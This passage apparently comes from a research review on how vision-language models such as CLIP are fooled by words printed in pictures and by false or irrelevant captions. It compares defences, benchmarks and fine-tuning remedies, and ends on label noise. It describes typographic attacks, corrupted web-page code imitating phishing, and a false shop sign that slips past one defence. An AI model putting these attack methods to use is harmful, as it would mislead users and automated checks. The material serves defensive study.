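A head could attend to text without influencing the answer, so Hufe and colleagues also changed the chosen heads' attention directly. Misleading words had less effect when they made the summary token attend more to itself and less to the picture, and more effect when they did the opposite. This is good evidence that the heads carry the words to the summary token.

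### What switching off the heads gains and costs

The largest gain on ImageNet-100 pictures with printed words was 22.06 percentage points, from 46.7% to 68.8%, and the other four models gained between 17 and 21. The group had chosen the heads using pictures of the same kind, so RTA-100, which contains photographs of real notes, is a fairer test. The gains there were about 12 to 17 points.

The method also worked on a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions. On one set of pictures, printed labels lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off heads raised it to 81.4%.

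On clean ImageNet-100 pictures, no repaired model lost more than 0.7 points of accuracy. The largest loss on any clean dataset was 1.7 points, for one model on aircraft types. Reading accuracy fell much more. Hufe and colleagues showed the models pictures of single words and had them choose the right word from a list. The repair lowered accuracy by about 8 to 30 points, depending on the model and the length of the list. With the short list, the smallest model fell from 55.5% to 25.0% and the largest from 74.8% to 54.5%. The repaired models can still read to some extent, which may be why misleading words still fool them fairly often.

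Hufe and colleagues tested a much simpler defence, which used a text detector to find the writing in each picture and blurred it before CLIP received the picture. On pictures with printed words, this beat Dyslexify with all five models, by between 2 and 11 points, and it changed accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 pictures by less than 0.3 points. But the detector has to process every picture, whereas Dyslexify changes the model once. The comparison covers only text printed in standard fonts, which is probably easier to detect than handwriting on a crumpled note.

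### Finding the heads without labels

Dyslexify needs labelled pictures, and testing attention heads one by one took one to seven hours per model on the full ImageNet-100 training set. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster method, which considers what a head passes on as well as where it attends.

A head's output is itself a vector, and some direction in it may stand for written words. Nobody knows that direction in advance, so the method tries many random ones. Let *V<sub>j</sub>* be the amount of information that patch *j* offers in a given direction, and let *A<sub>j</sub>* be its attention weight. The head's output in that direction is *F* = Σ*A<sub>j</sub>V<sub>j</sub>*. The weights come from a softmax over scores *s<sub>j</sub>*, and differentiating gives

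$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j}=A_j\,(V_j-F)$$

A patch therefore matters if the head attends to it and its value *V* exceeds the current average *F*. For example, with a weight of 0.2, a *V* of 3 and an *F* of 1, the result is 0.4, so raising the patch's score by 0.1 would raise the output by about 0.04. The method averages the positive results over the patches with added text, does the same for the other patches, and divides the first average by the sum of the two. It then averages this ratio over all the random directions and pictures. In each layer, it selects heads whose average ratio is well above that of the others.

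This took 1,280 pictures without class labels and less than a minute per model. The next table gives average accuracy over five CLIP models on three collections of real notes and on clean ImageNet-100 pictures. Defense-Prefix, a method by Azuma and Matsui, adds a trained token to the class descriptions. The clean figure for the unrepaired models is from Hufe and colleagues. The other figures are from Liu and colleagues, who took the Dyslexify results from its authors.

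| Repair | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 81.2% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 81.4% |
| Dyslexify | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% | 81.0% |
| Concept localization | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 81.0% |

Liu and colleagues report an average advantage of 6.1 points over Dyslexify, but they reran Dyslexify with much less data than the original study used. With the original results in the table, the advantage falls to about 4.6 points. The ranking also varies between models. Dyslexify did better on both RTA-100 and PAINT with the second-smallest model. The Disentangling and PAINT datasets have only 180 and 110 pictures, so a difference of a few points on either could easily be due to chance.

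The two methods cannot have found exactly the same heads, because Liu and colleagues searched only the last fifth of the layers, and the head with the highest Dyslexify score in the base-sized model is around the middle. Information about written words seems to pass through several heads in turn, and interrupting it at different points can have a similar effect.

### Meaning or letter shapes?

Hufe and colleagues trained classifiers that could predict which of 100 words was in the picture. The classifiers could have done this from the shapes of the letters alone, so this result doesn't show whether the image encoder represents what a word means.

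Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, made a dataset called ToT to test whether an encoder represents a word's meaning or its letter shapes. It pairs synonyms, which look different but mean the same, and look-alikes, which have different meanings. An encoder that represents meaning should place synonyms close together and look-alikes far apart, while one that represents letter shapes should do the reverse. Wang and Ma tracked the pairs through the encoder's layers and also measured intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the encoder's vectors vary.

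In the early layers, spelling and meaning competed. Later, as the intrinsic dimension fell, the models became more accurate about meaning, but mostly because they got better at distinguishing similar spellings. Clear differences in meaning appeared only in the final block of layers. Wang and Ma conclude that the models build their representation of text largely from its visual texture.

An example from Cao and colleagues fits this view. When "goose" was printed on a picture of a duck, CLIP also gave a high score to "goase", a nonsense word with a similar spelling. But spelling cannot explain why "meow" led CLIP to output "Siamese cat" in the 2021 experiments, because the two have no word in common. This link does not require much understanding either. Pictures with "meow" on them often have captions about cats, so an encoder could learn to connect those four letters with cats directly.

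*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested defences for two generative VLMs by editing only the misleading text in 600 pictures. Before the edits, the models answered 57.1% of the questions correctly on average. Changing the text's appearance, such as by using a different font, rotating it slightly or blurring it, raised this to 64.6%. Changing its meaning raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% for clean pictures.

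This is consistent with Wang and Ma. The changes in appearance were mild and mostly left the words legible, while the changes in meaning included deleting the word or replacing it with random letters, which also changes its appearance. Replacing the misleading word with a synonym would be a better test. In generative models, the language model could also derive a word's meaning even if the encoder supplied only its spelling.

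### Repairs that leave the image encoder alone

Defense-Prefix adds one trained artificial token before each class name, so that a description becomes something like "a photo of a [token] clock", and leaves the image encoder unchanged. The written word still affects the picture's vector, but the token changes the vectors of the descriptions that CLIP compares it with. Hufe and colleagues found that, on one larger model, this raised accuracy on Disentangling by 32 points, compared with 10 for Dyslexify, but Dyslexify did better on RTA-100 and PAINT. The prefix also lowered accuracy on clean aircraft pictures by 3.4 points. It works only for models that compare pictures with class names.

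Fine-tuning changes the whole model. Ilharco and colleagues, whose method is also called PAINT, trained CLIP further on the task they wanted to repair and then averaged the old and new weights:

$$\theta=(1-a)\,\theta_{\text{old}}+a\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

Increasing *a* strengthens the repair but preserves less of the model's general ability. The repair requires access to the weights and enough computing power to train them, so customers of a closed commercial model cannot use it.

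QuISE needs no access to the model's internals. It edits the picture, taking the user's question into account:

1. The model lists the text in the picture and selects the parts that might affect its answer to the question. A separate program finds where they are.
2. The model picks two replacements for each part, both unrelated to the question and to the rest of the picture.
3. An editing program makes two new versions of the picture, one with each set of replacements, and the model answers the question for both.
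4. If the two answers agree, QuISE uses that answer. If they differ, or if one is invalid, it keeps the answer to the original picture.

For the clock with a "taxi" note, the replacements might be two abstract words, and the model should answer "clock" both times. Lu and colleagues chose unrelated words after comparing four kinds of replacement. Text relevant to the question could still mislead the models, while irrelevant text had little effect, whether or not it fitted the picture.

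In tests on four generative models with SCAM and two other collections, QuISE corrected between 68% and 75% of the answers that misleading text had made wrong. It introduced errors in about 1% or fewer of the answers that had been right despite the text. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on SCAM's handwritten notes rose from 89.7% to 98.6%. On a harder collection, for which a VLM had devised the misleading text itself, it rose from 17.1% to 63.7%. Asking the models to look for suspicious text before answering was much less effective, and it slightly lowered GPT-4.1-mini's overall accuracy. QuISE's main drawback is that it has to query the model many times and edit the picture twice for a single question.

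### What if the model needs to read?

A model that cannot read is of little use for road signs, invoices or medicine packets. Cao and colleagues accept this and recommend using a separate program to recognize text. That is reasonable if a system only has to name objects, but less convenient when an answer depends on both the text and the scene, for example when a user asks which of two shops is closed.

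Experiments by Lin and colleagues show how training data affects this trade-off. They trained BLIP, a model that can also describe pictures and answer questions, on different sets of three million pairs, and then trained it further for each task, including finding the picture that matched a caption. For captions that required reading, the model found the right picture 70.1% of the time if all its first training pictures had contained writing, and 31.8% if none had. For ordinary photographs, it scored 42.9% if all had contained writing and 50.0% if none had. More writing did not always improve reading, though. Training on pairs that matched almost entirely through their text lowered the results to 60.1% for captions that required reading and 26.6% for ordinary photographs, so a model seems to need a mixture.

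Generative models need a repair that depends on the question. RIO-Bench tests these models with questions about pictures. One part adds misleading text to the pictures and asks about the objects, so the model has to ignore the text. Another part uses clean pictures, on which a defence that damages the model's general ability should lose points.

Liu and colleagues used RIO-Bench to test their head removal on seven generative models. Accuracy rose by 0.01 to 1.7 points on pictures with misleading text and changed by −0.3 to +0.6 points on clean pictures. The gains, which the abstract calls "substantial", are tiny compared with CLIP's average gains of about 17 to 27 points on the three collections of real notes.

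The difference in design may explain this. CLIP's answer depends on a single summary token, so keeping text information out of that token has a large effect. Many generative models have no summary token and pass all the patch tokens to the language model, so written words can reach it by many more routes. When Liu and colleagues searched for attention heads, they had to use the patch token in the top left corner in place of a summary token. Hufe and colleagues had already warned that Dyslexify might not help much in such models.

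QuISE depends more directly on the question. If a user asks what a sign says, the model should give different answers for the two edited pictures because they contain different words, and QuISE then keeps the model's original answer. Lu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 clean pictures with questions that required reading. Qwen2.5-VL kept 80.5% of its original score with QuISE, but only 40.5% when the method made a single edit and always trusted the result. Requiring three edited versions to agree raised the 80.5% to 83.2% but corrected slightly fewer attacks. On about 3,000 clean pictures that required no reading, none of the three models tested changed a right answer to a wrong one.

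Losing a fifth of the score on reading questions is still a serious drawback for a system that mostly handles documents. The score drops when the model gives the same wrong answer to both edited pictures, for instance because it relies on the surroundings once the real words are gone. QuISE also offers little protection when the question is about the misleading text. If someone covers a shop's sign with a false one and a user asks for the shop's name, the model will probably give different answers for the two edited pictures, and QuISE will then return the false name.

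## What does a false or irrelevant caption beside the picture do?

Generative VLMs often receive a picture along with text, such as a caption, a passage from a search result or the code of a web page. This text reaches the language model without passing through the image encoder, unlike a word written inside the picture. It can contradict the picture or be true but irrelevant.

### Captions that contradict the picture

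In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested ten VLMs on 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages. They asked each question with text that supported the right answer (matching), text that supported a wrong answer (corrupted), and text unrelated to the question (irrelevant). GPT-4o wrote most of the matching and corrupted texts. For web pages, the text was the page's code, and the corrupted version contained another brand's name, as a phishing site's code might. The prompt warned the models that the text could contain errors.

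For each question, the group collected the model's answer from the picture alone, from the text alone and from both together. They kept the questions for which the first two answers differed and calculated the text preference ratio:

$$\text{TPR}=\frac{p_{\text{text}}}{p_{\text{text}}+p_{\text{picture}}}$$

Here *p*<sub>text</sub> is the share of these questions for which the answer given with both sources matched the text-only answer, and *p*<sub>picture</sub> is the share for which it matched the picture-only answer. If 60 of 100 answers match the text, 20 match the picture and 20 match neither, the ratio is 60 / (60 + 20), or 75%.

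The table gives the results for photographs. LLaVA-NeXT is another name for LLaVA 1.6.

| Model | Accuracy, picture alone | Accuracy with corrupted text | Text preference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 82.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 81.0% | 37.6% | 74.4% |
| Phi-3.5 | 75.7% | 35.2% | 74.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 67.6% |
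| Molmo 7B | 76.3% | 49.3% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |

Seven of the ten models followed the text in more than half of the cases where it conflicted with the picture, despite the warning. The open models lost between 27 and 51 points of accuracy, while GPT-4o lost 8 and Claude Sonnet lost none.

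Qwen2-VL's ratio was almost as low as GPT-4o's, but its accuracy fell by 35 points. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither source, and many of Qwen2-VL's new errors were probably such answers. False text can therefore lower accuracy substantially even when the ratio is low.

The results also varied by task. On mathematical figures, where GPT-4o got 58.9% right from the picture alone, its text preference ratio rose to 49%. When it identified the brand behind a web page, the ratio was below 1%, and false names in the code did not reduce its accuracy. Molmo's accuracy on the same web pages fell from 87.4% to 41.4%, which would be a serious weakness in a tool for detecting phishing.

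### What makes a model follow the text

Telling models to focus on the picture instead of the text had little effect. It lowered Qwen2-VL's average text preference ratio from 16.8% to 14.2%. With corrupted text, it raised LLaVA-NeXT 7B's accuracy from 28.7% to 34.3%, still far below the 79.5% the model reached without any text.

Larger models in the LLaVA-NeXT family followed false text less often, but even the 34B model followed it in about two thirds of the conflicts. The 34B model was also slightly better than the 7B model at distinguishing true text from false. The 7B model followed both almost equally, with ratios of 86.3% for matching text and 85.5% for corrupted text. The gap was about 12 points for the 13B model and no wider for the 34B model.

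Deng and colleagues also moved the text ahead of the picture in Phi-3.5's input, which increased the model's preference for text whether the text was matching, corrupted or irrelevant. They tested this on only one model, so other models might respond differently.

The group also used a keyword search to find passages that shared words with the question but had nothing to do with the picture. The more closely a passage matched the question, the more often models gave the same answer as when shown only the text. For Molmo, the ratio was just over 10% with the best-matching passages, compared with 59.4% with text that deliberately supplied a wrong answer.

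Models tended to follow the text or the picture, whichever they were more confident about. When a model gave a high probability to its text-only answer and a low one to its picture-only answer, it usually chose the text, and vice versa. This is a correlation, but it fits the results on mathematical figures, and a similar pattern appears with irrelevant captions.

### Captions that are true but irrelevant

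To measure the effect of irrelevant text, a researcher has to know that the text really does not contain the answer. The main part of MoGround, the dataset by Zhou and colleagues that introduced the distraction rate, checks this for every question:

1. A language model receives a picture with its caption. It writes one question about a detail that only the picture shows, and another about a fact that it adds to the caption.
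2. The model answers each question three times, using the picture alone, the caption alone and both together.
3. A picture question stays in the dataset if the model answers correctly with the picture alone and with both, but wrongly with the caption alone. A text question has to pass the reverse test.

In one example, the caption of a still life mentions a bird's nest, and the question is how many eggs are in the nest. About three quarters of the 14,373 candidate questions failed the test, and 3,418 remained after the group removed duplicates.

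Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote and checked the questions about photographs and charts, and Gemini 3 Flash did the same for paintings and medical scans. Because each model checked its own questions, the researchers had the other model answer a sample of 240, and it agreed on 94%. Two authors also checked 250 questions by hand and found that the single-source rule held for about 97%. Around 4% had a wrong answer marked as correct, which is a concern because some distraction rates are equally small. However, using only the picture questions that passed the human check changed no model's rate by more than 1.7 points.

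Zhou and colleagues then tested seven open models with two to eight billion weights. The table shows the models' accuracy on picture questions without a caption, followed by the share of those correct answers that became wrong with the caption.

| Model | Accuracy, picture alone | Distraction rate | Photos | Charts | Paintings | Medical scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 8B | 88% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 4.5% | 3.8% | 6.2% |
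| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 87% | 5.4% | 4.6% | 3.6% | 5.3% | 12.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 78% | 5.9% | 3.8% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 82% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 71% | 9.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% | 4.5% | 8.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 68% | 10.8% | 6.7% | 24.5% | 11.5% | 15.8% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 46% | 13.6% | 15.0% | 14.5% | 8.9% | 10.6% |

Charts and medical scans were the worst on average, at 11.3% and 10.5%, compared with 6.8% for photographs. The paper lists paintings among the kinds of picture more prone to distraction, but their average in this table is only 6.2%. Two models did worse on photographs than on the other kinds combined.

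Accuracy fell by less than these rates suggest. For LLaVA 1.5, the captions turned 128 right answers wrong but also turned 107 wrong answers right, so accuracy fell by 1 point. The largest drop for any model was 3.1 points.

Some of the changed answers may also have little to do with what the caption says. When the group replaced each caption with meaningless filler of the same length, an average of 3.6% of the correct answers still became wrong, compared with 7.8% for the original captions. The figure was 5.8% for real captions of other pictures and 5.6% for the original captions with their words shuffled. The content of the caption clearly adds to the problem, but almost half of the effect could come from having any additional text.

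Models that were better at answering from the picture alone were also harder to distract. Across 70 combinations of model, kind of material and source, a straight line fits the rates well (a correlation of −0.90):

$$\text{distraction rate}\approx 27-0.26\times\text{accuracy from the right source alone}$$

Both quantities are percentages, so the line predicts a distraction rate of about 6% for a model with 80% accuracy. To check whether this trend only reflected differences between models, the group shrank the pictures. This reduced each model's accuracy, and distraction rose along nearly the same line. The number of weights did not predict distraction, although the models covered a narrow range of sizes.

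A caption changes an answer most easily when that answer scored only slightly above the alternatives. Zhou and colleagues measured this with the margin, which is the right option's score minus the highest wrong option's score before the caption is added. In a randomly chosen pair of questions, one whose answer the caption changed and one whose answer it did not, the first has the smaller margin about 87% of the time.

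### When the picture is the distraction

In the same test, irrelevant pictures almost never changed a correct answer to a text question (0% to 0.5% of the time), which might suggest that only text distracts models.

But the text questions were very easy. A typical caption describes a brain scan "of a 45-year-old male", and the question is how old the patient is. The language model had added one explicit fact to the caption and written the question about it, so all seven models answered at least 99% of the questions correctly from the text alone. Their margins were so large that a picture could hardly have changed the answers.

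The group therefore assembled a harder set, called MoGround-Retrieved, from existing tests. It has 2,261 questions about photographs that require some general knowledge, and 2,496 reading-comprehension questions from school exams. They added an unrelated caption to each photograph and an unrelated picture to each exam passage, and removed captions that gave away or contradicted an answer.

| Model | Accuracy, picture alone | Accuracy, text alone | Distraction by text | Distraction by pictures |
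|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 90% | 91% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 90% | 90% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| InternVL3 8B | 96% | 96% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 96% | 82% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 99% | 85% | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 86% | 74% | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 85% | 66% | 5.3% | 8.8% |

On this set, pictures distracted five of the seven models more than text did, although the difference for InternVL3 could be due to chance. The four with a clear difference were also much worse at the reading questions than at the photograph questions. Easier passages would probably reduce or even reverse the difference, so its size depends partly on which questions were chosen.

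A third set, MoGround-Human, produced the opposite result. A person wrote its 125 captions, and those for the picture questions mention wrong options without answering the question. One photograph shows a shop full of hats, and the question asks for the colour of the one hat unlike all the others. The answer is red, but the caption lists white, blue, green, beige and black, three of which are among the options. On this set, text distracted every open model more than pictures did. With captions added, the models got wrong an average of 27.4% of the picture questions they had answered correctly without them, and LLaVA 1.5 got more than half of its own wrong.

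### Do models always follow the text?

Deng and colleagues' results support their claim of "blind faith" in text for only some of the models they tested. The claim fits the older open models, especially LLaVA-NeXT, better than it fits Claude Sonnet, which followed corrupted text in 9.6% of conflicts about photographs and 3.2% of those about documents.

The MoGround results show that pictures can distract models too, but they do not contradict the findings on false captions. MoGround measures whether a model keeps an answer it already had, whereas the text preference ratio measures which of two conflicting answers it gives. A model could therefore ignore nearly all irrelevant captions and still follow most false ones. Both studies suggest that the less reliably a model can use the source with the right answer, the more easily the other source affects it.

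Zhou and colleagues also tested two 2026 proprietary models on the picture questions with handwritten captions. The distraction rate was 9.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. Both rates are much lower than the open models' average, but the two best open models, InternVL3 8B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, each had 11.3%. With only 63 picture questions, the rates amount to about five changed answers for Gemini and seven for Claude. The group considers these results consistent with the straight line. However, Claude was 95% accurate without captions, and at that accuracy the line gives a distraction rate of about 2%, so captions written to mislead the model evidently do more harm than ordinary ones.

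### Wrong answers without any caption

A model can also give the answer that is usually true instead of the one the picture shows. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) show models a picture of a boy who has written the wrong result for a sum, and ask what he wrote. He wrote 110, but most models answer 114, the correct sum. This is an example of a language prior, an expectation that the model learned mostly from text.

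The ViSiP-Bench test has 4,500 pictures of unusual but possible scenes, some photographed and others generated by AI. Each model first answers without the picture, which reveals its expectations. The test then drops the questions the model guessed correctly and measures how often the model repeats its wrong answers after receiving the picture. Because models have different expectations, the remaining questions differ for each one.

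Of the 24 models, GPT-5.5 repeated its expected answer least often, at 26.0%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 28.6%. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the best open model, InternVL3.5 38B, were both just over 30%. Current models therefore still often make this kind of error on questions chosen to provoke it.

In Ma and colleagues' overall results, the problem mostly lessens as models get larger, although they write that it does not improve with model size. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the rate falls steadily from 63.2% for the 3B model to 37.0% for the 72B one. In InternVL3.5, it falls from 51.5% at 2B to 30.0% at 38B. The main exception is InternVL3, whose 38B and 78B versions both have a rate of about 37%. The claim may still be true for some categories of question.

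A caption can strengthen such expectations even if nothing in it is false. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, asked models to fill a blank in captions such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach". In the picture, the women are playing soccer and the men are playing volleyball, but the sentence makes "volleyball" the likelier word. The group measured the strength of the prior as

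$$p_{\text{prior}}=\frac{P(\text{expected word})}{P(\text{expected word})+P(\text{right word})}$$

where both probabilities come from the model without the picture. If it gives "volleyball" 49% and "soccer" 1%, the prior is 0.98. Across 2,839 captions, a stronger prior went with more wrong answers in all five models.

The researchers asked simpler questions to find out where the process fails. Models that wrongly filled in "volleyball" could usually confirm that soccer was being played and that the women were playing it, but they often also agreed that the women were playing volleyball. Models correctly rejected such false statements in only 16% to 30% of the cases where they had kept the word they expected, compared with 53% to 61% of the cases where they had corrected it to match the picture.

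This could mean models struggle to rule out misleading details in the picture. But the right answer was "yes" for the first two kinds of question and "no" for the third, so a general tendency to answer "yes" could also explain part of the result.

To test the prior more directly, Fang and colleagues reworded 500 captions to weaken it, for example by changing "holding up to her" to "holding in front of her". This intervention could change the final word even when the models' answers to the simpler questions stayed the same. However, rewording changes more than the prior, and the group selected the pairs to show that the effect can occur, so the pairs can't be used to estimate how common it is.

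### Attention, and keeping the sources apart

One proposed explanation is that models attend too little to the picture. In *Look on Demand*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the attention scores in Qwen3-VL 8B as it began its answers to science questions. Before the softmax, text tokens scored about 2.5 times as high as visual tokens on average. Text tokens similarly scored higher in LLaVA 1.6 7B.

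The ratio is hard to interpret because the softmax depends on differences between scores. Scores of 5 and 2 have the same ratio as 0.5 and 0.2, but the first pair gives the text token about 20 times the weight of the visual token, and the second only 1.35 times. There are also often many more visual tokens than text tokens. Zhang and colleagues summed the scores for each type and still found a higher total for text, but a sum of raw scores is not a share of attention either. Their measurements are correlational and did not involve false captions.

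If lack of attention to the picture were the main cause, increasing it should help considerably. When Ma and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-VL 8B in a slightly smaller test of remedies, the rate at which the model repeated the expected answer fell only from 42.7% to 42.1%. That experiment tested language priors, so attention could still matter more with a false caption.

Models may also fail to track which information came from the picture and which from the caption. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, gave 11 models pictures with unrelated captions and asked them to describe either the picture or the caption. Each model's score was how often it described the requested source minus how often it described the other, so a model that always used the right source would score 1 and one that used each equally often would score 0. Gemma 3 12B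 and Qwen2.5-VL 32B scored close to 1, while many smaller models were less reliable. The better models can therefore distinguish the two sources when the prompt names one, but this may not prevent errors on questions such as "What is this?", which name neither.

Hua and colleagues then used several interventions to find out how three of the best models do this. Many models have special markers around the picture and a label such as "Caption:" before the text. Removing or swapping these did not stop the models from describing the picture accurately. When the prompt asked for the caption, however, they described the picture about as often, and InternVL3 did so even more often. One would expect the opposite from a model that always follows text.

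The markers also influence the tokens around them. The group processed the input with the markers, saved the internal states of the picture and caption tokens, and inserted them into a run without markers. In Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, this raised the score for caption requests from about 0 to 0.6. Adding trained vectors to the markers had an even stronger effect and made Qwen2.5-VL 32B almost always describe the wrong source. These experiments are good evidence that the models use information about the source, but they do not show how often losing it causes ordinary mistakes.

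Zhou and colleagues also traced the answers through the models' layers. Models settled on one option fairly suddenly, between 45% and 89% of the way through the network, and on distracted questions they settled on the wrong one. In Qwen2.5-VL 3B, the researchers replaced the internal state at that point with the state from a run without the caption. This corrected 93.5% of the distracted answers, compared with 24.3% when the state came from a different question. The high rate is less surprising given that the inserted state came from a run in which the model had answered correctly. Removing features that were common to distracted questions worked no better than removing random ones, so there may be no single "distraction" signal to remove.

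Deng and colleagues suggest that the cause is the training data, which usually has far more plain text than text with pictures. With *N* text examples and *M* picture examples, their upper limit on the error for picture tasks includes a term proportional to *N*/(*N* + *M*), while the corresponding term for text tasks is proportional to *M*/(*N* + *M*). With nine times as many text examples as picture examples, these factors are 0.9 and 0.1. This explanation remains a hypothesis, because an upper limit on average error does not determine whether a model follows the text or the picture when they conflict.

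### Remedies and their costs

Warnings are easy to add to a prompt but do not work well. On MoGround, telling models that the caption might be irrelevant raised the distraction rate by 10% of its original value on the main set and barely changed it on the retrieved set. Asking models to reason step by step was worse, raising the rate by 57% on the main set and 158% on the retrieved set. Ma and colleagues likewise found that step-by-step reasoning made Qwen3-VL 8B repeat its expected answer more often, in 47.7% of cases instead of 42.7%. Both experiments used open models with at most eight billion weights, and larger models trained to reason might respond differently.

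Contrastive decoding runs the model once with both sources and once with only the text, and then pushes the answer towards whatever the picture contributed. For each option, the corrected score is

$$\ell^*=\ell_{\text{both}}+\mu\,(\ell_{\text{both}}-\ell_{\text{text}})$$

Suppose that "taxi" scores 2.0 with both sources and 2.5 with the text alone, while "clock" scores 1.8 with both and 0.5 with the text alone. With *μ* = 0.5, the corrected scores are 1.75 for "taxi" and 2.45 for "clock", so the model now gives the right answer, "clock". The version that Zhou and colleagues tested applies this correction only when the model is unsure. It reduced distraction by 27% on the main set and 19% on the handwritten one, but did not reduce it on the retrieved set. It also requires running the model a second time for every question.

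Fine-tuning has a larger effect. Deng and colleagues trained two models on just 1,000 examples, including some with matching, corrupted and irrelevant text. LLaVA-NeXT 7B's accuracy on photographs with corrupted text rose from 28.7% to 71.3%, and Qwen2-VL's rose from 50.8% to 82.7%. But the models made less use of correct text, and LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy with correct text fell from 92.3% to 87.6%. Its accuracy with the picture alone fell by 2 points. The benefits carried over well to web pages, but LLaVA-NeXT improved by less than 1 point on mathematical figures.

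MoGround's fine-tuning method teaches models when to disregard a caption. For questions about the picture, it removes the caption half the time and otherwise uses a true or a deliberately false one with equal probability. For questions about the text, it always keeps both the picture and the caption. Zhou and colleagues then added half of the resulting weight change to the original weights. This is the same as averaging the old and new weights, as in the PAINT method for written words. Using more of the change eventually damaged the models' general abilities.

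The distraction rate fell by an average of 51% on new questions from the main set (from 7.6% to 3.7%), 47% on the handwritten set and 29% on the retrieved set. Reductions for individual models ranged from 4% to 73%. Accuracy on four general tests fell by 0.1 points on average, and by 1.2 points for the worst-affected model. When models answered in their own words instead of choosing an option, the distraction rate fell by only 11% to 39%.

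The method has drawbacks that the general tests do not show. On the retrieved set, it lowered LLaVA-NeXT 8B's distraction by captions from 2.4% to about 1.5%, but raised its distraction by pictures from 3.0% to 5.4%. For that model and those questions, the method seems to have caused more errors than it prevented. Qwen2.5-VL 3B did better, as its distraction by captions fell by about 0.6 points and its distraction by pictures rose by 0.3 points.

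Training against language priors involves a similar compromise. One method Ma and colleagues tested penalizes answers the model would give without the picture. It reduced how often Qwen3-VL 8B repeated the expected answer from 42.7% to 32.1%, but the model's score on a difficult visual reasoning test fell from 55.9% to 41.9%. Their own method trains the model on sentences about unusual but real situations that contradict its strongest expectations. It reduced the rate to 35.1% and left the reasoning score almost unchanged at 56.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote both the training sentences and the test scenarios, so the improvement might be smaller on other material.

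Leaving out the caption prevents all distraction by text, but works only if the answer is in the picture. Zhou and colleagues tried something close to this by inserting the internal state from the picture-only run for every question. This prevented most of the distraction on picture questions, but accuracy on text questions fell by 27 to 70 points. When they trained a detector to choose where to intervene, accuracy on text questions hardly changed, but distraction fell by only 2% to 22%.

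## How much do wrong training labels hurt a classifier?

A supervised classifier can learn a task well even when most of its training labels are wrong, as long as the errors are random and enough correct labels remain. Errors that follow a pattern do much more damage, and the mistakes people make when labeling usually have a pattern.

The best-known evidence for the first point comes from *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added randomly labelled pictures to three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks) and ImageNet. They trained networks on these collections and tested them on correctly labelled pictures.

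| Collection | Random labels per correct one | Best network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 4-layer convolutional network | over 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 101-layer residual network | over 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 18-layer residual network | over 70% (top-5) |

Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the five the network scores highest, so the ImageNet figure is based on a more lenient measure than the other two. The type of network also mattered. A perceptron, the simplest kind of network, reached only 40% on MNIST with 100 random labels for every correct one.

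Rolnick and colleagues kept every correct label and added random ones. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so even with ten random labels for each correct one, the network still had all 50,000 original correct labels. About 82% of the labels in this mixture were wrong, since a random label is right one time in ten. Most other studies corrupt a share of a fixed dataset, so every wrong label replaces a correct one. Corrupting 82% of the original 50,000 labels would have left only about 9,000 correct ones.

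*Pre-Train To Gain* (Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth, 2025) replaced 80% of CIFAR-10's labels with wrong ones, and the network's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 27.3%. This network was smaller than the one in the 2017 study and went through the data only ten times, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

### Why the correct label still wins

Let *a* be the number of random labels for each correct one, and *K* the number of classes. A label picked from the mixture is one of the original correct ones with probability 1/(1 + *a*). Otherwise it is random, and a random label still names the right class one time in *K*. For any picture, this gives

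$$P(\text{right class})=\frac{1}{1+a}+\frac{a}{(1+a)K},\qquad P(\text{each wrong class})=\frac{a}{(1+a)K}$$

On CIFAR-10, with *K* = 10 and *a* = 10, the right class has a probability of 0.091 + 0.091 = 0.182, and each wrong class has 0.091. On MNIST, with *a* = 100, the right class has 0.109 and each wrong class has 0.099. Wrong labels far outnumber right ones, but no single wrong class is as common as the right one. On ImageNet, the errors are spread over so many classes that the right label is about 200 times as common as any one wrong label.

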